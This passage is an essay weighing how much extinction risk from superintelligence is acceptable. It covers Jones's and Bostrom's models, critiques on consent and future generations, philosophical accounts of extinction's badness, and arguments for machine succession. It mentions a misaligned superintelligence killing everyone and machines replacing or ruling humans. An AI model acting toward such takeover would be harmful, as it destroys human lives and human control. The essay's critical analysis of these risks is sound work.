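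Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Suppose AI brings infinite consumption and γ is 2. When Jones discounts the future less, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because people have more to lose. But if AI also halves mortality, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The model keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and with so little discounting, the extra people outweigh almost everything else.

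The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, thinks that AI able to double lifespans would surely change the birth rate too. If AI raised population growth from 1% to 2% a year, a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a 52% risk of extinction, compared with 30% in the original model. If each additional person adds less value than the last, as with additional consumption, the planner would accept only 8%. The choice between these views about population affects the acceptable risk far more than whether growth is 10% or infinite, and no economic data can show which view is right.

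A limit that seems reasonable for one decision can also be disastrous as a general policy, as harsimony points out. If humanity accepted a 30% risk at each of five turning points, it would have only a 17% chance of surviving all of them.

People could also delay adopting AI. Houlden considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, when AI would make the economy grow by 30% a year. The pause is worthwhile only if the value of extra consumption falls fairly slowly as people get richer, because they would then run the AI for long enough to benefit from the lower risk. At best, the pause raises the value of the future by about 3.3%, but in other cases it lowers it by around 0.4%. These results depend on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Jones agrees that it may be best to wait while the risk is still falling, and says that calculations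 like his apply once it can't fall any further.

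## How much risk longer lives could justify

Jones found that halving mortality could justify a much larger risk of extinction than extra income could. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could end death from ageing, and he finds that this could justify an even larger risk.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as some critics do. A patient with severe heart disease might live for several more months without a bypass operation, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds it adds many years of better health. Everyone now alive is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest will die within decades. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and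 Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

"Everyone" means something different in the two sentences. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone alive today will die but their descendants can carry on, whereas extinction leaves no descendants. Bostrom deliberately keeps to the person-affecting view and leaves future generations for later work. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether the world is a computer simulation.

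### The life-expectancy threshold

Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, rejuvenation medicine will keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. When that risk is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by the risk, or about 1,400 years.

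Let x be the probability that superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. Even at a 90% risk of annihilation, the average person could expect 140 years, more than three times as many as without the launch.

This limit depends on curing ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

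The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly hazard rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the value of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If life after the launch is twice as good, the 97% limit rises to 98.6% and the 33% limit to 67%. If it is ten times as good, even the extra 20 years would justify a risk of up to 93%.

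### How long to wait for a safer launch

People could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's timing model, 2.5% of people die each year while they wait (1/40), and the risk from superintelligence falls by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk saves more expected years of life than the deaths in the meantime cost. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

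(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and people should launch once the risk is below about 19%. The table combines this formula with waiting times from the paper.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
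|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, people would die waiting for very little extra safety. If it falls by 90% a year, almost all of it is gone within two years. A long wait makes sense between these extremes, when progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but slow enough to take many years.

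If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching immediately gives an average life expectancy of 700 years, and waiting 9.4 years raises this to about 910. Reducing the risk to 1% would take 37 years. By then, according to the model, 60% of the people now alive would have died, and the average would be only about 570 years.

However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, but Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most of the deaths come towards the end of those years. With a death rate of 0.76%, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6% instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. The true wait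 would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the model's short waits still depend a good deal on the 2.5% rate.

### Discounting and the value of extra years

The 97% limit also depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as the coming year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 40 years has a present value of about 18 years, and a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of only about 33. The limit then falls to 44%, because most of the added years are so far in the future.

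Discounting usually lengthens the best wait too. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. But if life would be much better after the launch, an impatient person also wants that improvement sooner, which can shorten the best wait. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if only the length of life changes. If life also becomes twice as good, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

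The prospect of better lives after launch justifies a shorter wait, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, nobody should launch while the risk is above 34%, however wonderful life would be afterwards. A better future gives people more reason to reach it soon, but also more reason to make sure they survive to enjoy it.

Many people would value ten extra years more if they expected to live 30 years than if they expected to live 1,390. Bostrom allows for this with a risk-aversion parameter of 0.26, a typical value in health economics. With a 3% discount rate and a doubled quality of life, this lengthens the wait in the 50% example only from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still about 21%.

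A value of 0.26 describes someone very willing to take risks. Leaving discounting aside, such a person would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. Bostrom says that few people would accept a 50% chance for the same gain, and many would surely refuse at 40% too. With the same kind of utility function, someone who would accept at most a 10% risk to double their remaining years would accept up to 42% in exchange for 1,400 years of life. That risk is still very large, but it is less than half the original limit.

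### The old, the sick and the poor

The best time to launch differs from person to person. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Under Bostrom's undiscounted formula, someone with eight years left should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. People whose lives are miserable also have less to lose and more to gain from a launch.

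A prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the old and the sick can't wait for better odds. The argument also applies to the poor, because people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

Prioritarianism could instead favour the young, if what matters is that everyone gets a full life of about 70 years. On this view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", an 80-year-old has already had their share, and the launch mainly endangers people who haven't. He replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which rejuvenation would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining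 year for excellent health.

The study shows that many old people value their remaining time highly. But a prioritarian could agree that an 80-year-old would benefit from another century and still think a child has the stronger claim to reach 70. The study can't settle how much the old should count, because that is a question about fairness.

### Rapid development and a short pause

The paper's more detailed model separates the time needed to build a sufficiently capable system from any pause before people deploy it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its abilities in their work. In one scenario, where the system already exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that.

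With a 3% discount rate, a doubled quality of life and risk aversion of 0.26, the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Each pause ends exactly when one of the assumed phases ends. We therefore can't learn from the model whether research would really speed up so much once the system exists, or for how long.

If people can also choose how quickly to build the system, it often looks best to build it fast and then pause before launch, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is ten years away at the normal pace, the risk is 20% today, and safety research on weaker systems reduces it by 5% a year. The best plan is then to build the system as soon as possible and pause for 1.3 years, launching with a risk of about 10%. Building it at the normal pace and pausing for 3.6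 months would reduce the risk to about 8% but delay the launch by nine years.

Safety tests can make the pause more useful by showing whether to extend it. In one of the paper's scenarios, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because people can launch sooner when the results are good.

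The plan works only if someone can pause at the end. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead to take extra precautions, but he puts that lead at a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would probably outlast it. A company that hurried to build the system and then felt unable to stop would have followed only the dangerous part of the advice. Government pauses could last longer, but Bostrom warns that they might push research into secret or military projects, or become permanent. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

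### Whether the long lives would arrive

Bostrom assumes that a successful launch brings the new medicine to everyone. If fewer people benefit, the 97% limit falls, but slowly at first. If only a tenth of people get 1,400 years and the rest still get 40, the average is 176 years and the limit is 77%. If only one person in a hundred benefits, the limit is 25%.

The limit also depends on what medicine would achieve without superintelligence. If ordinary research would produce the same treatments in 20 years, people would have an average of about 865 years left even if superintelligence were never launched, and the limit would fall to 38%. If ordinary research had only a 10% chance of doing so, the limit would still be 91%.

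Commenters complained that the paper never estimates how likely such treatments are, though it does examine what would happen if mortality fell that far before the launch. If the system already exists and the risk starts at 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if the discount rate is also halved. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that it has been slow so far. His reply is fair, but it also gives people who fear superintelligence a reason to fund ageing research that doesn't depend on it.

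Other commenters objected that the model's worst outcome is death. A superintelligence, or the people who controlled it, might instead keep others alive in misery. If each year of misery were as bad as an ordinary year is good, a 3% chance of 1,400 such years would cancel the value of the 40 years people have left now. Nobody knows whether the chance is anywhere near 3%, but anyone whose argument relies on very long lives should also consider that those lives could be bad.

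### Nearly everyone's life for a few long ones

According to a footnote in the paper, the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. One commenter pointed out what this implies. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each. The survivors would have 4,200 years between them, more than the 4,000 that all 100 people would otherwise have had in total, so the launch is an improvement under the simple model.

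Bostrom replied that the simple model was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that his later models include more factors. He also pointed out that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. They could object to killing 97% of people for the benefit of the rest, yet accept a gamble in which everyone faces the same odds.

This answers the charge of unfairness, but not the objection, which Jones's models also face, that extinction leaves no survivors to rebuild. The commenter added that launching at high risk is often optimal in the later models too. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the optimal launch in the undiscounted timing model comes when the risk is still 32%. Few people would kill a third of humanity to lengthen the lives of the rest, and anyone who cares about future generations should think a 32% chance of extinction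 is worse.

### Consent

People can't opt out of a launch that might kill everyone the way a patient can refuse surgery. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's silence about consent "shockingly elitist". He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority.

In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the paper ignores the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that a patient normally makes the final decision, but that someone can still analyse the options to inform it. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it is useful to know which way to nudge them.

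We can legitimately weigh the risks and benefits without settling who should choose. But the surgery comparison is persuasive partly because we imagine a patient who agrees to the operation. Without consent, a closer comparison would be a surgeon who operates on a whole town because the average resident stands to gain. In the Politico poll, more people in each of the six countries wanted to pause AI development than to continue it, so Häggström's condition does not currently seem to be met.

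Under his condition, a majority of fairly young and healthy people could refuse the launch, and a dying person who would gladly take the risk would lose their only chance. That person didn't consent to waiting either. Still, the launch could kill people who would otherwise have lived for decades, while waiting leaves the dying person with the illness they already had. But a vote alone doesn't settle what the majority owes to those who can't wait.

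Häggström fears that politicians and AI executives will use the paper to justify hurrying. He thinks Bostrom can always defend himself by saying that he was only exploring one perspective, and wants Bostrom to take responsibility for publishing that perspective first. Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery comparison and forget the restrictions. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and added that he has no particular talent for staying "on message". The paper makes the restrictions easy to forget, because in its conclusion Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating that this holds only from the perspective of people now alive.

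### Children and later generations

Even people now alive care about more than how long and how well they live. They want their children to live, and many want humanity to continue. Häggström guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and would think the question absurd. He cites no survey, and people might answer differently if they were ill and believed the cure would work. But he is right that the paper mostly measures people's welfare and gives little weight to their other wishes.

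Bostrom considers love for relatives. A grandmother might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have many years to lose, while the grandchildren might want an earlier one to save her. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That may be true of relatives who are already alive, but a wish for humanity to continue always counts against risking extinction, with no opposing wish to offset it.

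One commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned like this, they would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out. The commenter also asked how politicians would react if everyone became infertile but lived out their lives happily. Politicians would surely call this a catastrophe, though the infertility would hardly matter if only the welfare of existing people counted.

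Bostrom answered that he would not claim the person-affecting view is correct, and that it might be one part of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. He is probably right about governments, but caring somewhat about what happens after they die is enough for people to reject his results.

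Even a modest concern for later generations could justify a much longer wait. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch in the undiscounted model is after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19%. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 20 years and launch at a risk of 6%. Their life expectancy would still be about 820 years.

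*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) considers humanity's survival instead of individual lifespans. In the model, a safe superintelligence protects humanity from other dangers, so humanity should deploy it once waiting longer would add more risk from those dangers than it would remove from AI. If the other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction a year, and the risk from AI again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait about 38 years and deploy at a risk of just under 1%. If other dangers were greater or safety progress were slower, accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and Binder was surprised by how easily this could happen. He also warned that people who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to accept more risk.

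## What would be lost if humanity ended

Bostrom's 97% limit counts only the years that people now alive would gain or lose. Philosophers have proposed at least three further losses: the lives of people who would never be born, the point of much of what living people do, and the projects humanity would leave unfinished. Each has different implications for technological progress, and some philosophers deny that it is a loss if future people are never born.

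If everyone died today, about 8.2 billion people would lose roughly 40 years each, or 330 billion years of life in total. That would be terrible, but as Bostrom's limit shows, it does not by itself rule out a very risky launch.

But these deaths can't be the whole loss, since most people would think it terrible if everyone became infertile, even if nobody died early.

### Parfit's three outcomes

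In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to say the opposite.

Parfit's conclusion depends on counting the descendants survivors could have. If only people now alive count, he is clearly wrong. With today's population, a war that killed 99% of people would kill 8.1 billion, and one that killed everyone would kill 82 million more. But Parfit notes that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so its history so far may be a tiny fraction of what is possible.

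His ranking would hold even if humanity's future were far shorter than a billion years. If the survivors' descendants eventually had 130 million babies a year, as people do now, they would replace everyone the war had killed in about 62 years. For someone who thinks that creating a happy person matters only 1% as much as saving one, the births would take about 6,200 years to matter as much as the deaths. The ranking does depend on the survivors recovering and their descendants' lives being good on the whole.

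Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. The other group cares more about science, art and progress towards a just world, and expects the highest achievements to come in future centuries.

Parfit seems to have been right about public opinion. In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber found that most people did not consider extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, though more did when prompted to think about the long-term consequences. Warren (2019), in *We’re not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, blames a reliance on gut feelings. If that is right, many people who disagree with Parfit have overlooked his reason rather than rejected it.

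Someone who accepts Parfit's ranking would consider a technology that might kill billions but leave survivors much less bad than one with the same chance of killing everyone. They would then have little reason to be reassured by technology's good record, because humanity could have recovered from nearly all of past technologies' failures.

A review of Ord's *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books objects that this way of valuing the future could require almost unlimited sacrifices. Let V be the value of one century of civilisation. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If that risk stayed the same, humanity could expect to last six centuries, so its future would be worth 6V. If people gave up every dangerous technology and lived on nuts and berries, only natural risks of about one in 10,000 a century would remain, so the future would be worth 10,000V.

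But this figure assumes that a century of foraging is worth as much as a century of modern civilisation. Before farming, the world probably supported fewer than ten million people, about 0.1% of today's population. Even if foragers were as happy as people are now, a century of their lives would contain a thousandth as much happiness as a modern century, and their whole future would be worth about 10V. That isn't much more than 6V. Ord himself also thinks humanity needs risky technologies to flourish.

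The objection is stronger against less drastic sacrifices. Permanently halving the risk to one in twelve would make the future worth 12V. That would justify giving up almost half the value of every century, which is still a lot to ask of people now alive.

### Whether the unborn lose anything

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns denies that extinction would wrong the people who never come to exist. She is a contractualist, so she thinks an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They can object only on behalf of individuals, not the world as a whole. A person who is never created bears no burden, and so has no complaint against a principle that allows us not to create them.

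She still thinks that causing extinction would usually be wrong, because it would bring early death and distress to existing people. On her view, the case against a dangerous technology depends on how it would affect them. A healthy child who stands to lose 70 years of life could have a strong objection, even if the average person stands to gain.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) give the best reply to her argument in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, which draws on Parfit's last paper. They accept that non-existence is not worse for anyone, but argue that existence can still be good for a person. If we choose not to create someone who would have a happy life, we fail to give that person a benefit, even though nobody suffers from the lack of it.

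Beard and Kaczmarek allow the claims of existing people to take priority over those of possible people. This avoids the problem with treating non-existence as a burden like any other. Almost everything we do affects who will be born, so almost every action would burden a vast number of possible people, and no principle would be acceptable to all of them.

Giving later generations even a little weight could greatly lower the acceptable risk. In the earlier gamble with patient successors, the highest acceptable risk was 33% if later generations didn't count and 3% if they counted as much as people now alive. If they count a tenth as much, it is 17%.

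Beard and Kaczmarek admit that they can't force contractualists to change their minds. Finneron-Burns can still insist that a wrong requires a victim. But the lack of a victim shows only that extinction doesn't wrong the people who are never born. An outcome can still be worse because it contains less that is good for people, and that is enough to support Parfit's ranking.

Many people share the intuition that adding happy people to the world is neither good nor bad. The philosopher John Broome points out that when governments assess road safety, they ignore the descendants of the people they save, who will enjoy far more well-being in total. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that governments ignore them because nobody can tell how their lives will go. This is plausible, but it weakens Beard and Kaczmarek's own case, since nobody can tell how people will live in ten thousand years either.

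Most people think it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be nothing but suffering. Any large population will include some miserable people. If their suffering counts against the future and everyone else's happiness doesn't count in its favor, then even a future in which 99 people in 100 are happy is worse than no future.

David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. For example, people feel sorry for those who suffer in distant countries, but nobody pities the happy people who might have lived on an empty island. He infers that coming into existence is always a harm, and that it would be better if humanity died out.

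Benatar wants humanity to end through people no longer having children. He thinks death is bad for those who already exist, so his view doesn't support risking their lives. But it implies that extinction takes nothing from people who are never born, and that progress which helps humanity last longer also prolongs the harm he sees in being born.

The strongest reply to Benatar is that it is unclear how the absence of pain can be good when there is nobody for whom it is good. He can answer that it is good judged by the interests of the person who would have suffered. But then the absence of happiness is a loss judged by the interests of the person who would have been happy. Benatar is right that nobody on the empty island is deprived, but he is wrong to assume that an outcome can be worse only if it deprives someone.

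Benatar's view also implies that a long and blissful life with a single pinprick would be worse than never existing. He accepts this, but most people would reject it. Their disagreement doesn't refute him, but his premise about pleasure and pain is less certain than the belief that such a life is worth having.

### What people now alive would lose

Someone who rejects Parfit's concern for possible people may still want humanity to continue. Scheffler (2012) argues in *The Afterlife* that much of what people value in their own lives depends on others living after them. He calls this continued existence of other people "the afterlife."

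He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He expects they would lose interest in many things they now do. Cancer researchers, for example, might see little point in their work, because a cure could be decades away and would help people for only a short time even if they found it tomorrow. The same could be true of reforming a government, having children or writing a book for future readers.

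Part of the horror is that the asteroid would kill people's loved ones. To remove that factor, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has been born for more than 25 years. Everyone can live out a normal life, but the people in the novel sink into apathy and despair, and some hardly enjoy food, music or sex. Scheffler makes the weaker assumption that people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, which he calls the "afterlife conjecture".

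Everyone now alive will be dead before long, but nobody lists this among the world's major problems. Universal infertility would not shorten anyone's life, and would mean only that no new people were born. Scheffler concludes that if people would still regard it as a catastrophe, then in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to them than their own survival.

Scheffler argues that the last generation would be appalled even if robots guaranteed them a comfortable old age, so having nobody to look after them would not fully explain their despair. He also doubts that the despair would come only from the shock of the news, since people who grew up knowing they were the last generation might never have much confidence in what they did.

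Scheffler admits that these are guesses about a situation nobody has faced, and people might adapt better than he expects. He also accepts that some things would still matter, including friendship and relief from severe pain. But his claim about projects like cancer research is convincing, because their main purpose is to help people in the future.

The argument applies less directly to a sudden extinction. If a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone without warning, nobody would spend years in despair. But Scheffler also suggests that the value of some activities depends on whether humanity continues, not just on whether people believe it will. Researchers who had spent 20 years on a treatment would have failed to help the patients they had in mind, even if they died without knowing it. Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation does not include this loss.

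People don't seem to need humanity to last forever. In the film *Annie Hall*, the young Alvy Singer won't do his homework because the universe will end in billions of years, and the audience laughs. Humanity will end eventually, so if each generation's efforts were worthless without a worthwhile generation after it, the last generation's efforts would be worthless, and so would those of every generation before it.

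It is more plausible that people need humanity to last only long enough for their own projects to succeed. If so, Scheffler's argument gives a strong reason to avoid extinction in this century but a weak reason to care whether humanity lasts one million years or two. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books concludes that people should protect the future for as long as their own values require and leave the rest to their successors. But this requires humanity to survive long enough to have successors.

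Scheffler gives people a reason to want humanity to survive, but not to want faster progress. His argument only requires that later generations continue what people value now.

### Unfinished projects

In *The Fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) calls nuclear weapons "a nemesis of all human intentions, actions, and hopes" and compares humanity's self-destruction to "a death in the cradle". Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, while a typical mammal species lasts about a million.

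The comparison doesn't explain what humanity would miss by dying young, because people know roughly what a child would have grown up to do, but nobody knows this about a species. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) gives a more precise account by distinguishing projects that can only continue from projects that could be completed. Art may have no final goal, in which case extinction would merely stop it. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, so extinction would also leave it unfinished.

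Knutzen compares such projects to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the victory even though they die before the race ends. But finishing has value only if the goal is worth reaching, and a pointless project doesn't become worthwhile just because people have spent centuries on it.

This value is separate from happiness. Suppose people a thousand years from now will be equally happy whether or not they discover a single theory of all physical forces. Knutzen thinks the future with the discovery would still be more meaningful. One might object that this is like arranging people with lamps into a beautiful pattern nobody will ever see. Knutzen replies that people who do science, unlike the people holding the lamps, are pursuing something valuable and can find meaning in it.

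*Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) argues against adding values of this kind to the value of future people's lives, because the two inevitably conflict. Knutzen accepts that they can conflict and leaves open how much weight unfinished projects should have. Two values can both be real even if they conflict, but anyone who appeals to both must say how they would choose between them.

In Knutzen's account, a benefit of progress can be urgent without being a reason for humanity to continue. Feeding the hungry is more urgent than launching another space probe, but there would be no hunger if there were no people. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to continue.

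Unlike Scheffler's argument, this one supports progress as well as survival, because a species that stopped learning would never complete science. But Knutzen accepts that if humanity had no valuable projects left to finish, its extinction would involve no loss of this kind. So if a superintelligence completed science and then killed everyone, little would be left unfinished, at least if a machine's discoveries count as human achievements. Unfinished projects can therefore be only a small part of what makes extinction bad.

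### Whether past progress would have been a mistake

Suppose a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone in 2040. Someone might conclude that technological progress had been bad all along. That conclusion confuses four separate questions:

- Did technology make past people's lives better?
- Was humanity's whole history better than a longer and poorer one would have been?
- Did the people who advanced technology act reasonably, given what they knew?
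- Was the last step worth taking?

Extinction would hardly change whether technological progress was good for people in the past. If a vaccine saved a child from smallpox in 1950, and that child lived to 80, extinction in 2040 could not take those years away. The main exception, which Scheffler identifies, is that work people did for the sake of later generations would have failed.

The question about humanity's whole history is harder. People have lived a combined total of roughly 660 billion years since 1750. If each of those years was three times as good as a year before industrialisation, which is a guess, a world that had stayed at its 1750 population of about 800 million would have matched their total value in about 2,500 years. That world would very probably have survived natural hazards for that long, and perhaps a hundred times longer.

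So a history that ended in 2040 would probably be worse in total well-being than the longer, poorer one. But if four in ten children still died before five, the poorer history would include the deaths of about 30 billion young children over those 2,500 years, and the grief that followed them. The shorter history is better in average well-being. Knutzen's account could favour it too, since a short history in which people come close to understanding nature might be more meaningful than a long one in which they learn little.

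Even someone who prefers the longer history need not regret vaccines or fertiliser, because the best history might have included both but not the machine that ended humanity. On this comparison, earlier progress was a mistake only if it made building that machine unavoidable.

### The order of good and bad times

Adding up well-being ignores the order in which it comes. In "Well-Being and Time" (1991), the philosopher David Velleman compares two lives with the same total. One begins with a deprived childhood and ends in success and a peaceful old age, while the other begins happily and ends in misery. Most people think the improving life is better.

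If this were true of a species, two histories with qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 would differ in value even though both add up to 6. Technology would have given human history the better, rising order until it suddenly ended. Extinction at the height of prosperity would then look better than a slow decline into poverty.

Velleman, however, thinks later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, and that an upward trend isn't good in itself. For example, two people each have ten unhappy years of marriage, followed by equal happiness. One divorces and marries someone else, while the other learns from the troubles and saves the marriage. The unhappy years were wasted in the first life but helped bring about the happiness in the second. By the same reasoning, if computers led to human extinction, decades of work that had seemed to improve the world would turn out to have helped cause that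 extinction.

However, Velleman's argument doesn't fully apply to a species. Someone who suffers early and prospers later gets the benefit of the better years, but a peasant who starved in 1315 gains nothing from full supermarkets in 2026. Velleman says that the order of a cow's good and bad moments doesn't make it better or worse off, because it can't think about its life as a whole. Humanity can't think about its history as a whole either, because only individual people can think.

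Individuals can still find meaning in history. Knutzen points out that a runner can want the team to win without believing that the team has interests of its own. People can likewise hope that human history doesn't end in ruin, and this gives them another reason to be careful. But even if it did end that way, a vaccine would have been just as good for the child it saved.

### Judging the people who took the steps

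People can act reasonably and still contribute to a disaster. Edward Jenner, who introduced vaccination against smallpox in 1796, had no reason to think that medical progress would help lead to dangerous machines, so it would be absurd to blame him if those machines caused human extinction. Beard and Kaczmarek mention the opposite case, in which someone acts negligently but by luck does no harm. That luck does not excuse the negligence.

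Later inventors had more warning. The physicists who built the atomic bomb checked beforehand whether it could ignite the atmosphere, and AI developers have had warnings since I. J. Good's in 1965. Unlike Jenner, a company that builds a superintelligence today can't claim it didn't know about the risk, although it might still argue that the benefits justify it.

Whether the last step is worth taking depends on what it could add and destroy from then on. Two centuries of better lives don't justify taking a greater risk, because people keep those benefits whether or not they go ahead. If anything, past progress is a reason to take less risk, since people in Jones's models accept less risk as they get richer.

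Whether the last step was justified also shouldn't depend on luck. Suppose a company launches a system that, on the available evidence, has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and the system turns out to be harmless. People would enjoy the cures and the wealth, and they might praise the founders for their courage. But the launch was still reckless if the benefits could not justify a 50% risk beforehand.

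## Outcomes in which humans are replaced, ruled or changed

Most of the calculations so far assume that humanity either survives to enjoy the benefits or dies out and leaves nothing of value. But machines could also replace people or rule them, and people could change beyond recognition. Some writers call these outcomes a loss of humanity, while others call them progress.

### The case for artificial successors

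In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been usurped by its "own artificial progeny". He compared the machines of his day to newborns, and expected machines to match people in complexity within a century and then surpass them. His essay *After Life* suggests that someone might look forward to this because human culture would "break free of its limiting Darwinian roots", with each generation designing a cleverer one instead of waiting for evolution.

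Comparing machines with children makes it sound acceptable for them to replace humans. Parents expect their children to outlive them and often hope they will achieve more. If machines inherited human knowledge and carried on human projects, people might feel the same way about them. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, retells a researcher's account of a Silicon Valley dinner for people who work in AI. The host told his guests that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead. The story is one guest's paraphrase of one host, so it is weak evidence of how common such views are.

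Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, thinks succession to machines or to technologically augmented humans is inevitable. He gave four reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how to run the world. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human level. And over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

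The first and last of these reasons are the weakest. Countries that agreed on little else phased out CFCs, so restricting one technology doesn't require a unified view of the world. And although humans dominate less intelligent animals, intelligence doesn't always bring power, since the cleverest humans rarely run countries.

Even if Sutton is right on all four points, they show only that succession will happen. Patel accepted them but wasn't reassured. Sutton told him that humanity's record is poor and that most people already have little influence over nation states or nuclear weapons. But someone who has little power now can still lose a lot if the new rulers are worse. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian who disliked the tsar would have wanted to know which kind was coming. Sutton agreed that people should try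 to make the future good, but warned them against feeling entitled to a good outcome because they were here first. He also said that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with calling it inevitable.

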